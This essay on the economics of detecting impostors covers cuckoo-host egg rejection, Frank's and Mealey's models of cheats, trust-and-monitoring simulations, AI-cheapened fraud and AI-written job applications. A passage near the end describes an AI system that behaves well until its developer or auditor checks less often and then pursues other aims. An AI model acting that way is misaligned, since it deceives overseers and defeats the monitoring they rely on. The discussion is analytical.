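Davies calculates the payoffs for the reed warbler, a small marsh bird that usually lays four eggs. Each payoff is the average number of its own eggs that a pair has left.

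| | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept everything** | 4 | 0 |
| **Try to reject** | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A pair with a cuckoo egg has three eggs of its own. When it tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg, it picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and ends up with nothing. In the other 70% of cases, it removes the right egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. Trying to reject the cuckoo egg therefore leaves the pair with an average of 1.75 eggs (0.7 × 2.5). Davies assumes that a pair without a cuckoo egg also makes a mistake 30% of the time, and loses 1.2 eggs when it does.

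So *B* is 1.75, *C* is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.4/2.15, or 19%. If cuckoos lay in 10% of nests, a pair that tries to reject their eggs ends up with about 0.19 fewer eggs of its own, on average, than a pair that accepts them. At 30%, it ends up with about 0.25 more.

The original analysis, *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism* (Davies et al., 1996), put the threshold between 19% and 41%. The upper figure may come from assuming that a pair that tries to reject when there is no cuckoo egg always loses 1.2 eggs, instead of only 30% of the time. The formula gives 41% under that assumption.

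When cuckoos are very rare, even hosts that seldom mistake their own eggs for a cuckoo's can do better by accepting every egg. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, calculated that with cuckoo eggs in 1% of nests, a pair does better to accept everything if it would mistakenly throw out one of its own eggs in more than about one clutch in 190.

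### Reed warblers as cuckoos declined

Cuckoos laid in about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain, well below the 19–41% range in which rejecting well-matched eggs starts to pay, and the warblers mostly accepted such eggs. At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, the main study site, the rate was 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The 1985 rate is inside that range, so it is not clear whether the birds should have rejected well-matched eggs that year.

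When a cuckoo has visited a nest, it is more likely that one of the eggs is a cuckoo's. Davies et al. found that warblers usually rejected the foreign egg if they had seen a cuckoo at the nest. In theory, they should always reject it if a sighting proves that the cuckoo has laid, but a sighting doesn't prove this because cuckoos also visit nests just to inspect them.

Cuckoos then became scarce. In *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, Thorogood and Davies (2013) report that the share of nests with a cuckoo egg at Wicken Fen fell to 1% by 2012. Over the years, researchers had put painted model eggs into nests there, some obviously different from a warbler's eggs and others a good match.

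| Model eggs rejected | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously different | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Good match | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Good match, after a model cuckoo at the nest | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

(Davies gives a higher figure, 56%, for rejection after seeing a stuffed cuckoo in the 1980s.)

The warblers had become more tolerant of eggs that most warblers had once thrown out. In the 1980s, 96% of pairs mobbed a cuckoo at the nest, and by 2012 fewer than half did. They mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not become less aggressive in general. Thorogood and Davies think the change was too fast to be genetic and that individual birds adjust to the local risk.

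Seeing a cuckoo also no longer led the warblers to reject well-matched eggs. Thorogood and Davies suggest that many of them no longer recognised cuckoos as a threat. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* reports a later experiment at the same site, when about 5% of nests had a cuckoo egg. Warblers became more likely to reject a foreign egg only if they had met a cuckoo both at their own nest and on a neighbour's territory, after alarm calls drew them there.

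Birds can stop rejecting foreign eggs even when they still recognise them. At a Welsh lake where cuckoos never laid in reed warbler nests, Lindholm watched the warblers peck at a model egg up to 100 times in half an hour. They clearly recognised it as foreign but often kept it. Placing stuffed cuckoos in the reeds and playing cuckoo calls for several hours a day did not make them reject more. Warnings alone may therefore not restore a defence that has weakened while impostors were rare.

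Direct experience of parasitism can quickly make hosts more likely to reject foreign eggs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, gave blue model eggs to grey bushchats, a cuckoo host in China. Only one of 18 pairs rejected the blue egg, compared with six of 11 pairs that had just thrown out an obviously foreign white egg. The groups were small, and the second group received the blue egg later in incubation, so they had also had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like.

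Results differ for the great reed warbler, a larger relative. Štětková, Šulc and colleagues, in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo*, filmed 70 nests in the Czech Republic in which a real cuckoo had laid. Hosts rejected the egg at 20 of the 49 nests where they had seen the cuckoo laying and at six of the 21 where they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How closely the egg matched in colour did affect rejection. This is consistent with the threshold, because cuckoos laid in more than three-quarters of the nests in that area, so a sighting added little to what the hosts could already expect. But even with impostors this common, hosts kept the cuckoo's egg at 44 of the 70 nests.

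### When foreign eggs outnumber the host's own

The cuckoo finch often lays two eggs in the same nest of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler. Stevens, Troscianko and Spottiswoode (2013), in *Repeated targeting of the same hosts by a brood parasite*, tested whether the second egg helps the first to escape detection. In Zambia they swapped eggs between prinia nests, so that foreign eggs made up from a quarter to three-quarters of a clutch.

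A host might recognise a foreign egg because it looks different from the rest of the clutch, or by comparing each egg with a memory of what its own eggs look like. Prinias rely mainly on memory. In 48 trials where at least half of the eggs were foreign, they threw out one of their own only three times, and they removed every foreign egg and nothing else 25 times. A bird that removed whichever egg looked different from the rest would have made far more mistakes.

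As foreign eggs made up more of the clutch, prinias needed a larger difference in colour before they would reject them. From these trials, Stevens and colleagues predicted that prinias would reject real cuckoo finch eggs that closely matched their own in colour 64% of the time when one egg in four was foreign, and 9% of the time when two in three were. These estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 29–89% and 1–45%. The effect also depends on a close match, and about a quarter of random pairings of prinia and cuckoo finch eggs matched that closely. Averaged over all pairings, predicted rejection stayed at roughly 80% regardless of the share of foreign eggs.

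A second foreign egg can make the prinia's two sources of information conflict. When one egg in four is foreign, the other three resemble each other and match the prinia's memory, so both sources indicate that the same egg is foreign. When there are two foreign eggs and one of the prinia's own, the matching pair is foreign and the prinia's egg is the odd one out. An exact memory would resolve the conflict, but eggs vary within a clutch and look different from different angles and in different light. With fewer of its own eggs to check its memory against, the prinia can be confident only about large differences.

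Cuckoo finches seem to exploit this. Of 62 nests with cuckoo finch eggs, two-thirds had two or three from the same female, and 36 had none of the prinia's own eggs left. A cuckoo finch can also benefit from laying twice in a nest because its chicks don't kill their nest-mates. A common cuckoo's chick does, so a female would gain little from a second egg in the same nest. But where several cuckoos lay in one nest, hosts can have the same difficulty. In *Foreign egg retention by avian hosts in repeated brood parasitism*, Moskat, Hauber and colleagues found that great reed warblers in Hungary reject a single foreign egg more often than they reject several.

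### More vigilance or a worse comparison

Warblers rejected impostors more often when they were common, while prinias rejected them less often. These results are compatible because "common" refers to different things. For the warblers, it meant that a larger share of nests had a cuckoo egg. Each of those nests usually had only one, so the egg was no harder to pick out, and hosts had more reason to look for it. For the prinias, it meant that foreign eggs made up a larger share of a single clutch, which changed what hosts had to compare. Cuckoo finches laid in only about 19% of prinia nests across the area.

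The formula treats *B* and *C* as fixed while *p* rises. If impostors also make the comparison harder, the host picks the right egg less often, which lowers *B* and raises *C*, so the threshold rises too. The table shows how far it would move for a reed warbler if everything else in Davies's example stayed the same. (At 70% the threshold is 17% and not 19%, because Davies rounded one of the payoffs.)

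| Chance of getting it right | Share of impostors above which rejecting pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 30% | 53% |

Suppose cuckoos begin to lay in 40% of nests instead of 10%. A host that still judges correctly 70% of the time should start rejecting. If the same change reduces its accuracy to 30%, it should keep accepting, even though it faces four times as many impostors.

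Hosts can also make foreign eggs easier to recognise. The zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, lays eggs of six distinct types, and each female generally lays only one type. In 90 experiments, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*) found that cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and threw out only one of their own eggs. But they accepted 35 of 38 foreign eggs of the same type. Dixit and colleagues estimate that cisticolas would accept about 15% of real cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 35% for prinias.

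Vigilance may eventually make impostors harder to detect by favouring better mimics. In the model from *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, hosts that learned more from experience became stricter about which eggs they accepted, and parasites' eggs came to resemble the hosts' eggs more closely.

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal gains protection by resembling a dangerous or unpleasant one, called its model, as many hoverflies resemble wasps. The protection falls as mimics multiply because predators learn from what they attack. A bird soon learns to avoid striped insects if nearly all of them sting, but it keeps attacking them if most make a harmless meal. McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, simulated predators that learned to tell ants from animals that walk like ants. The predators came to attack more than 70% of mimics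 when mimics were a third of all prey, but 58% when they were a twentieth. They also attacked more of the real ants when mimics were common. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* reports another simulation, in which protection depended on the number of models rather than their ratio to mimics.

These predators became better at spotting mimics because they found out what they had caught after every attack. Cuckoo hosts don't get this feedback, since even hosts that reject foreign eggs never reject a cuckoo chick. Similarly, people judging a chatbot's advice could tell a good adviser from a bad one only if they learned the correct answers.

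When impostors become common among people, it matters what people compare each case with. Someone who knows well what a genuine case looks like can safely become more suspicious. But a person who judges the cases in front of them against one another is more like a prinia with two foreign eggs in its nest, and may come to see the impostors as normal.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The warblers accepted nearly every egg when 6% of nests had a cuckoo egg, which resembles the truth-default and makes sense for the same reason. But they changed their behaviour when the risk changed. Levine's subjects did not adjust to the share of lies in this way, so the evidence for a flexible threshold is better in warblers than in people.

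A reed warbler's payoffs are also much the same at every nest, but a person's vary enormously, so no single threshold could describe how suspicious a person ought to be. If a car buyer loses 20 times as much by buying from a fraud as by passing up an honest seller, the buyer should walk away when more than about 5% of similar sellers are frauds. If ignoring honest directions wastes four times as much time as following false ones, a traveller should follow a stranger's directions unless more than 80% of strangers mislead.

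People also have more choices than a warbler, which can only keep a doubtful egg, remove it or abandon the nest. They can ask a question, check a document or begin with a small deal. An employer who turns away an honest applicant bears only part of the loss, whereas a warbler that throws out its own egg bears all of it. A threshold for rejection that suits the employer may therefore be too low once the applicant's loss is counted.

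The formula also takes the number of impostors as given. That is reasonable at Wicken Fen, where cuckoos and the warblers' defences declined together. Thorogood and Davies suspect that a shortage of caterpillars or worse conditions on migration and in Africa reduced cuckoo numbers, rather than better-defended hosts. Human cheats can respond to a defence much faster than cuckoos can evolve a new egg, and they may give up if it works. The acceptance threshold shows when suspicion is worthwhile at a given level of cheating, but not how many cheats a human population can support.

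## Two models of why human cheats stay a minority

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank proposed a model of how many cheats a human population can support, and developed it in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey used similar reasoning to explain why a small share of people are sociopaths.

### Paying to inspect a partner

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that being known as a blusher helps in situations that require trust, even though a blush can expose a lie. Guilt stops people from cheating even when they would get away with it. If others can see who is prone to guilt, honest people can find one another and make deals that exclude cheats.

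Suppose two cooperators who meet get 4 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0, and two cheats get 2 each. Partners meet at random, but a cooperator can give up 1 to identify other cooperators and deal only with them.

A cooperator who inspects gets 4 − 1 = 3, however many cheats there are. A cooperator who trusts everybody gets 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators. Inspectors therefore do better when *h* is below 75%.

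| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who inspects | Cooperator who trusts everyone | Cheat, if cooperators do whichever pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they inspect potential partners, so cheats can deal only with each other and do worse than cooperators. Above 75%, cheats are rare enough that cooperators stop inspecting, which lets cheats survive and do far better than cooperators. If the more successful type spreads, because people copy it or because it leaves more children, the population returns to 75% cooperators from either side.

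The 75% figure depends on the numbers chosen for the model. *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter from a teachers' manual for Frank's economics textbook, uses payoffs of 6, 0, 8 and 4, and lets cooperators buy goggles for 1 that reveal who is honest. Cooperators stop buying the goggles once they make up more than five-sixths of the population, so cheats settle at about 17%.

In both examples, the stable share of cheats equals what a cooperator gives up to inspect a partner divided by the value of an honest deal, which is 1/4 in one and 1/6 in the other. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, likewise concludes that the more people must give up to detect character, the more cheats a society will have. What a cheat gains from a victim does not affect the stable share. If that gain rose from 6 to 60, cheats would multiply faster whenever cooperators inspected less, but they would still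 stop at 25%.

Larger gains from cheating could matter in the long run, though. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* reports Frank's argument that natural selection favours more scrutiny when cheats do more damage. By a parallel argument, it would favour more manipulation when cheats gain more. Better manipulators would take more effort to inspect, which would increase the share of cheats.

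Inspection also has to leave honest people better off than cheats who deal only with each other. In the manual's example, honest people who buy goggles end up with 5, and two cheats who meet get 4 each. If the cheats got 5.5 each instead, honest people would die out.

### When every inspection has its price

The goggles are a generous assumption because one payment reveals everybody, whereas a landlord has to check each applicant's references. Suppose instead that each inspection lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.2, and that cooperators keep inspecting until they find an honest partner. If *h* is the share of potential partners who are honest, this takes 1/*h* inspections on average, leaving an average payoff of 4 − 0.2/*h*.

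Cheats then settle at about 5% of the population, as they would if goggles reduced the wearer's payoff by 0.2. But cooperators now disappear if they fall below 10%, because searching lowers their payoff below that of the cheats. If each inspection reduces the payoff by 1, inspecting is never better than trusting everyone, and cheats take over from any starting point.

The defence in Frank's model can work even when cheats are common if one payment covers checks on every partner. If people pay for each check, it can keep cheats to a small minority but may fail to reduce cheating in a population where nearly everyone already cheats.

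### Signs of honesty that anyone can read, badly

In the first version of the model in Frank's article, nobody pays to inspect others, but the signs of honesty are unreliable. The argument requires only the order of the four payoffs, not their exact size, as 鵜野 (2021) explains in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of the article. People can also choose a safer deal that requires no trust and is worth as much as a deal between two cheats.

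In the review's example, honest people score from 1 to 5 on visible signs of honesty and cheats score from 0 to 4. People pair off with others who have similar scores. Let the payoffs be 4 for exploiting someone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for the safe deal and 1 for being exploited.

- When almost everyone cheats, honest people risk cooperating only with partners who score above 4, because no cheat can. About one honest person in seven scores that high. Honest people then average 2.14 and cheats 2, so honesty spreads.
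- When almost everyone is honest, people cooperate with anyone who scores above 1, which about 86% of cheats do. Cheats average 3.7 and honest people 3, so cheating spreads.

Honest people and cheats each do better when they are rare, so the population ends up mixed. The score that people demand falls as honesty becomes more common, from 3.5 when about 20% of people are honest to 2.5 when half are and 1.5 when about 80% are. If the signs were perfectly reliable and free, honest people would drive out the cheats altogether.

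All of this requires that honesty be hard to fake. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are hard enough to fake, since many psychopaths look trustworthy. Collins suggests that cheats may stay a minority because people find them out and their reputations suffer. The weak results on judging trustworthiness from faces support Collins's doubt, although Frank's experiment with strangers who talked before they played counts somewhat against it.

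### Mealey's theory of sociopathy

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) applied these ideas to people of normal intelligence who lack social emotions such as guilt, shame and sympathy. The article puts them at 3–4% of men and less than 1% of women, and cites estimates that they make up about 20% of American prisoners and between 33% and 80% of chronic offenders. A typical burglar commits about five crimes a year before getting caught, while chronic offenders report 50 or more, and a few report two or three hundred.

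On this theory, sociopaths are cheats who show the signs of a cooperator. If people use emotions to predict what someone is likely to do, a person who can display emotions without feeling them can exploit anyone who relies on those displays. This works while sociopaths are rare. As they become more common, others grow more wary, and sociopaths meet each other more often.

Mealey proposed two routes to sociopathy. Everyone has some genetic predisposition to it, which varies across the population much as height does. Primary sociopaths have the strongest predisposition and become sociopaths in almost any environment, so every society should have a small and fairly constant share of them. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and start cheating in response to conditions early in life, so their share should vary from place to place.

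The theory therefore predicts that primary sociopaths should come equally from all classes and secondary sociopaths mostly from poorer homes, according to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Construction of Sociobiological Explanations*. On this theory, policies that improve childhood conditions could reduce secondary sociopathy but would do little about the primary kind.

### Does rarity keep sociopaths rare?

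Mealey's choice of the Prisoner's Dilemma drew criticism. In a one-off game between two people, cheating always gives the better result, so the game cannot explain a stable minority of cheats. A version of Chicken, played in random pairs across a population, would suit the theory better. In Chicken, a player does best by giving way to an aggressive opponent and being aggressive towards one who gives way.

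An exercise in the teachers' manual has the structure of Chicken. Two friendly people get 3 each, two aggressive people get nothing, and when the types meet, the aggressive one gets 5 and the friendly one 1. The types do equally well when one-third of people are friendly and two-thirds are aggressive, and this mixture is stable. To bring the aggressive share down to 3% without changing the other payoffs, two aggressive people who met would each have to lose about 64. Chicken therefore guarantees a mixture, but cheats are as rare as sociopaths only if the payoffs are carefully chosen.

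Mealey could reply that the theory never relied on the one-off game alone, since it also includes repeated meetings, reputations, and an arms race in which cheats get better at hiding and everyone else gets better at spotting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that neither cheating nor cooperation always wins in models with such an arms race. That answers the complaint that no mixture of the two is possible, but it does not yield a figure of 3%.

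Carmichael (1995), in *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, raised a related objection about Frank's model. In that model, a small rise in the number of cheats soon reverses itself, but it is not clear that this is true of sociopaths. Many other plausible models have no small, stable share of cheats. Researchers would need to know what early human societies were like to choose between these models, and Carmichael concluded that without such evidence they cannot say that sociopathy has an evolutionary origin. A later commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), argued that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

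More recent evidence is mixed. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) puts the prevalence of psychopathy, a closely related diagnosis, at roughly 1–3%, which fits the theory. People with psychopathic traits are also good at seeming genuine while they deceive, and students and prisoners with these traits cooperate less in laboratory games.

But Ene and colleagues doubt that psychopaths are a distinct type, since psychopathic traits vary by degrees across the whole population. The theory treats psychopaths as a separate kind of person, comparable to the male bluegill sunfish that stay small and sneak matings while others grow large and raise young. Genes explain 40–60% of the variation in psychopathic traits, and they probably make people vulnerable to psychopathy rather than causing it directly.

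Mealey's theory already allowed for a continuum and for the influence of childhood, so these findings count mainly against the idea of a fixed proportion of primary sociopaths. Low prevalence is weak support for the theory, since many conditions are rare for reasons unrelated to other people's wariness. The theory would have stronger support if people with the same traits did better where fewer others had them.

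Even if Mealey is right about sociopaths, they are only some of the people who cheat. The article suggests that many ordinary people also behave antisocially when they gain enough from it. Frank's model would cover them too, if people switch between honesty and cheating depending on which benefits them more.

### Trusting a partner after a good start

In Frank's model, cooperators either inspect a partner or don't. In real relationships, people often watch a new partner closely and relax later. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in monitoring and models whether it can survive among cheats.

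Agents in the model play repeated games in pairs, and they give up some payoff each time they check what their partner did. Some always cooperate, some always cheat, and some play tit for tat, which means checking every round. Trusting agents start with tit for tat, but once their partner has cooperated enough, they check only occasionally. If a check reveals cheating, they return to tit for tat permanently. A fifth type exploits this by cooperating until its partner checks less often, then cheating in every round. Agents tend to copy those doing better.

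Trusting agents were common in every kind of game Perret and colleagues studied, even though exploiters could prey on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trusting agents were the most successful type when checking reduced an agent's payoff moderately. When checking reduced it greatly, agents who always cheated became the most common, but there was still more cooperation than without the trusting strategy.

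An example shows why the exploiters do badly. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round, exploiting a partner is worth 1.5, and each check reduces the payoff by 0.25. Pairs stay together for 50 rounds, and agents trust a partner after three good rounds.

| | Trusting agents check one round in four | They check one round in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two trusting agents | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| An exploiter paired with a trusting agent | 8.3 | 34.2 |

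Two tit-for-tat players would get 37.5 each, so trust saves a lot of checking. If the partner checks one round in four, an exploiter can cheat for about four rounds and then gets nothing for the remaining 43. Exploitation is the better strategy only when relationships last seven rounds or fewer.

Trust also helps when agents make mistakes. A tit-for-tat player notices every mistake and retaliates, which can start a long feud, whereas a trusting agent misses any mistake in a round it doesn't check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when agents made mistakes 2–3% of the time. But checking only one round in 25 produced less cooperation in that game than checking one in four.

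People may behave similarly. Perret and colleagues describe an experiment in which players had to pay to see what their partner had done. Players checked less than when the information was free, and even less in later rounds.

The trusting agents succeed partly because the model is simplified. Perret and colleagues fixed in advance how much good behaviour earns trust and how often trusting agents check, so exploiters could not adapt to a level of vigilance while their victims adjusted it. Agents also could not regain lost trust, which ruled out cheats who apologise and start again.

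Pairs also stay together to the end, so an exploiter who has been caught is stuck with a partner who no longer cooperates. If exploiters could move on at once to someone who had not heard of them, the first column of the table would change greatly, because they would get about 8.3 from every seven rounds, or 1.2 a round, compared with 0.9 for an honest agent.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

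Human cheats have limited time, and each attempt uses time they could have spent on honest work. It also exposes them to discovery and the loss of future partners. The relative gains from cheating and honesty therefore matter in these models, because a person who could gain more by being honest has a reason to stop cheating.

The deployer of an AI system does not have to choose between cheating and honesty in the same way. Running another copy for fraud need not take a copy away from honest business, so the deployer can keep adding fraudulent copies as long as each one brings in more than it costs to run, even if an honest copy would earn more. The exploiter in the table who got 8.3 did far worse than the honest agent who got 46.3, but if that exploiter were an AI copy that cost 1 to run, its deployer would still make a profit.

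An attempt at exploitation pays on average when

success rate × gain > cost of the attempt.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each successful scam brings in $1,000. A human fraudster who spends $20 in time and expenses per attempt must fool more than 2% of targets to make a profit. If an AI system makes each attempt for 2 cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.002%, or one target in 50,000. The busiest offenders in Mealey's figures commit 300 crimes a year, and that many attempts would cost the AI's operator $6.

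Suppose people are so careful that only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The human fraudster would lose almost $20 per attempt and give up. The AI deployer would still make an average of 8 cents per attempt. A million attempts would yield $80,000 from about 100 victims, so the deployer would have no reason to stop.

This seems to conflict with the result that a cheat's gains do not affect how many cheats there are. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) reaches that result for impostors in general. If targets check some of the time, the amount of mimicry depends on how much they care about stopping it and how burdensome checking is, not on how much the mimics want to succeed. When mimicry becomes more rewarding, targets check more often until mimicry is no longer worthwhile.

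A simple version with the same figures shows where this fails. If a check always catches an impostor, targets can hold the human fraudster to a 2% success rate by checking 98% of the time, and the AI deployer to 0.002% by checking 99.998% of the time. Impostors would be no more common than before, but nearly everybody would be checking nearly everything.

If a check catches only 99% of impostors, checking about 99% of the time still holds the human fraudster's success rate to 2%. But the AI deployer succeeds in 1% of attempts even if people check every time, and that is 500 times the deployer's break-even rate. Once attempts cost little enough, an imperfect check cannot make them unprofitable, even if people always use it.

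The signs people look for may also stop working. In Frank's model, cooperators rely on displays that are harder for cheaters to produce, but a language model can produce warm or remorseful words as easily as any others. Perret and colleagues point out that AI can be especially hard to monitor. A listener can't easily tell whether paid promotion influenced a streaming app's recommendations, and someone who delegates a task to an AI agent may not know whether it acted in their interests. Language models can also generate plausible fake reviews, which makes a seller's reputation harder to check.

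AI could also make inspection easier. If an assistant cut the cost of inspection in Frank's model from 1 to 0.2, the stable share of cheats would fall from 25% to 5%. Whether AI leads to more cheating therefore depends partly on whether it aids deception more than inspection.

### Many honest systems, or many manipulative ones

In Frank's model, the effect of common AI counterparts depends on whether they are manipulative. Suppose half of everyone's partners are AI systems that always cooperate, and people can exploit them as they would a person. With so many honest partners, people stop inspecting, and human cheats multiply until they are again 25% of all partners, which means half of all humans cheat.

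Suppose deployers keep manipulative systems at 30% of all partners, however those systems fare. Honest people then always inspect their partners, because cooperators can't exceed 70%. Human cheats get 2 while honest people get 3, so human cheats become rarer. Honest people still do as well as they did when cheats were 25% of the population, as long as inspection works on AI and one payment covers every partner.

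### What could bring the limit back

People can refuse to deal with strangers. In *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, Beraldo and Sugden model a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people can decline to take part, and this option keeps the share of cheats down. Refusing would also work against AI, because an AI cannot cheat someone who never answers it. However, honest strangers would go unanswered too.

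Liability could make even successful fraud unprofitable. If courts traced one successful fraud in ten to its deployer and imposed a $10,000 penalty, the average penalty per success would cancel the $1,000 gain, however cheap the attempts were. A large deployer could also be easier to hold responsible than many small-time fraudsters, since a single case might cover every copy of its system. Liability would not deter a deployer whom the courts could not identify or reach.

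Charging for each message would raise the cost of trying to cheat. A 50-cent charge would raise the break-even rate in the illustration from 0.002% to about 0.05%. Raising it back to 2% would take a charge of nearly $20, which honest senders would also have to pay unless recipients could refund it.

Filters lower the success rate instead. Since the cost of an attempt fell a thousandfold, a filter would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to restore the old limit. A filter that stopped 99% would still leave fraud profitable if more than 0.2% of people fell for the messages that got through.

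Developers can also train their systems to refuse to deceive people. This would make deception harder for a dishonest deployer, who would have to get round the training or find another system. How much harder would depend on how good the alternatives were.

Another weakness of training is that a system may only appear to have learned the lesson. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter in their model to an AI system that behaves well at first, then pursues other aims once its developer or auditor relaxes. In the worked example, cutting checks from one round in four to one in 25 quadrupled the exploiter's gains. An auditor who checks less often after a run of clean results gives such a system the same opportunity.

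## Profiles and job applications written with AI

In Frank's model, cooperators look for signs of honesty that cheats find hard to fake. Employers have long read job applications similarly. Writing a letter for a particular job took time, so employers could infer that the applicant had made an effort. A language model can now write such a letter in seconds, and most applicants who use one are not trying to cheat anyone.

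### Why effort is informative

A costly signal is a display that is good evidence of a quality because those who lack the quality find it harder to produce. The economist Michael Spence applied this idea to hiring in 1973.

Suppose a letter tailored to the job is worth $10 to an applicant because it improves their prospects. A skilled programmer understands the job at once and spends time worth $4 on the letter, while a weaker one would need time worth $15 to write one as good. Only the skilled programmer gains by writing it, so a tailored letter is evidence of skill even if it contains no facts about the writer. It is also evidence of interest, because people who badly want a job have more to gain from the letter.

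An application fee would deter people who hardly wanted the job, but it would not distinguish skilled applicants from unskilled ones, because both would pay the same amount.

If an AI tool lets anyone tailor a letter for a few cents, the weaker programmer also gains by sending one. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are skilled and all tailor their letters, while the other 70 do so only if they use the tool.

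| Unskilled applicants who use the tool | Tailored letters | Share that come from skilled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100% |
| 10% | 37 | 81% |
| 50% | 65 | 46% |
| All | 100 | 30% |

In the last row, an employer who picks an applicant with a tailored letter does no better than one who picks at random. Nobody in the example has lied, and there are no more unskilled applicants than before. Tailored letters worked as a signal only while the tool for writing them was rare.

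### Before and after language models on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this collapse on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants spent about 90 seconds on average reading the job post and writing the proposal.

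To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals against their job posts on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about the specific job, such as whether the applicant understood its goal. These counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another by the same person. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

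They then calculated the price cut that would raise an applicant's chance of getting the job as much as an improvement of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in the proposal or reputation would.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A more tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| A better reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Employers had good reason to change. In the earlier period, hired workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later period that link disappeared. Workers who spent longer on their applications still tended to do better work, but employers could not see how long anyone had spent. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

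The proposals' scores were more spread out than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is partly because more able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers choose on price. Employers end up no worse off, because the lower wages make up for the weaker workers.

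These figures come from a model, and in the real market tailoring kept some of its value. The model infers each worker's ability from their price and the effort put into their proposals, so it can only measure the kind of ability that proposals used to reveal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around 19 April 2023, when Freelancer.com launched its AI cover-letter tool without warning. They measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between the letter and the job post. Workers who used the tool produced much more tailored letters, and those whose earlier letters were the most generic gained the most from access to it. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute.

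After the AI writing tool launched, the link between tailored cover letters and callbacks (private chats started by employers) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. People who wrote their own letters also got less credit for tailoring them, because employers could not be sure who had done the work. Employers gave a worker's reputation 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact.

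Employers who had recently hired on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers cut it by just over a quarter. Levine's subjects kept believing about two-thirds of messages regardless of how many were lies, but these employers noticed that a cue had lost its value and adjusted within a month. They also had money at stake and had received many letters that were suddenly polished.

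Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted almost no change in the number of hires. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large shift towards weaker workers, although AI may have helped weaker programmers do the jobs as well as win them.

### Better letters without more interviews

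A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the market. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, instead reports a randomised experiment with job-seekers. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT and the rest could not. Two recruiters from the company graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

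Letters written with ChatGPT scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Weaker letters improved most. But the recruiters were not significantly more willing to interview the writers. ChatGPT had improved the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. Students also asked ChatGPT for help with those reasons, without much success. ChatGPT removed more than a third of their language errors but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

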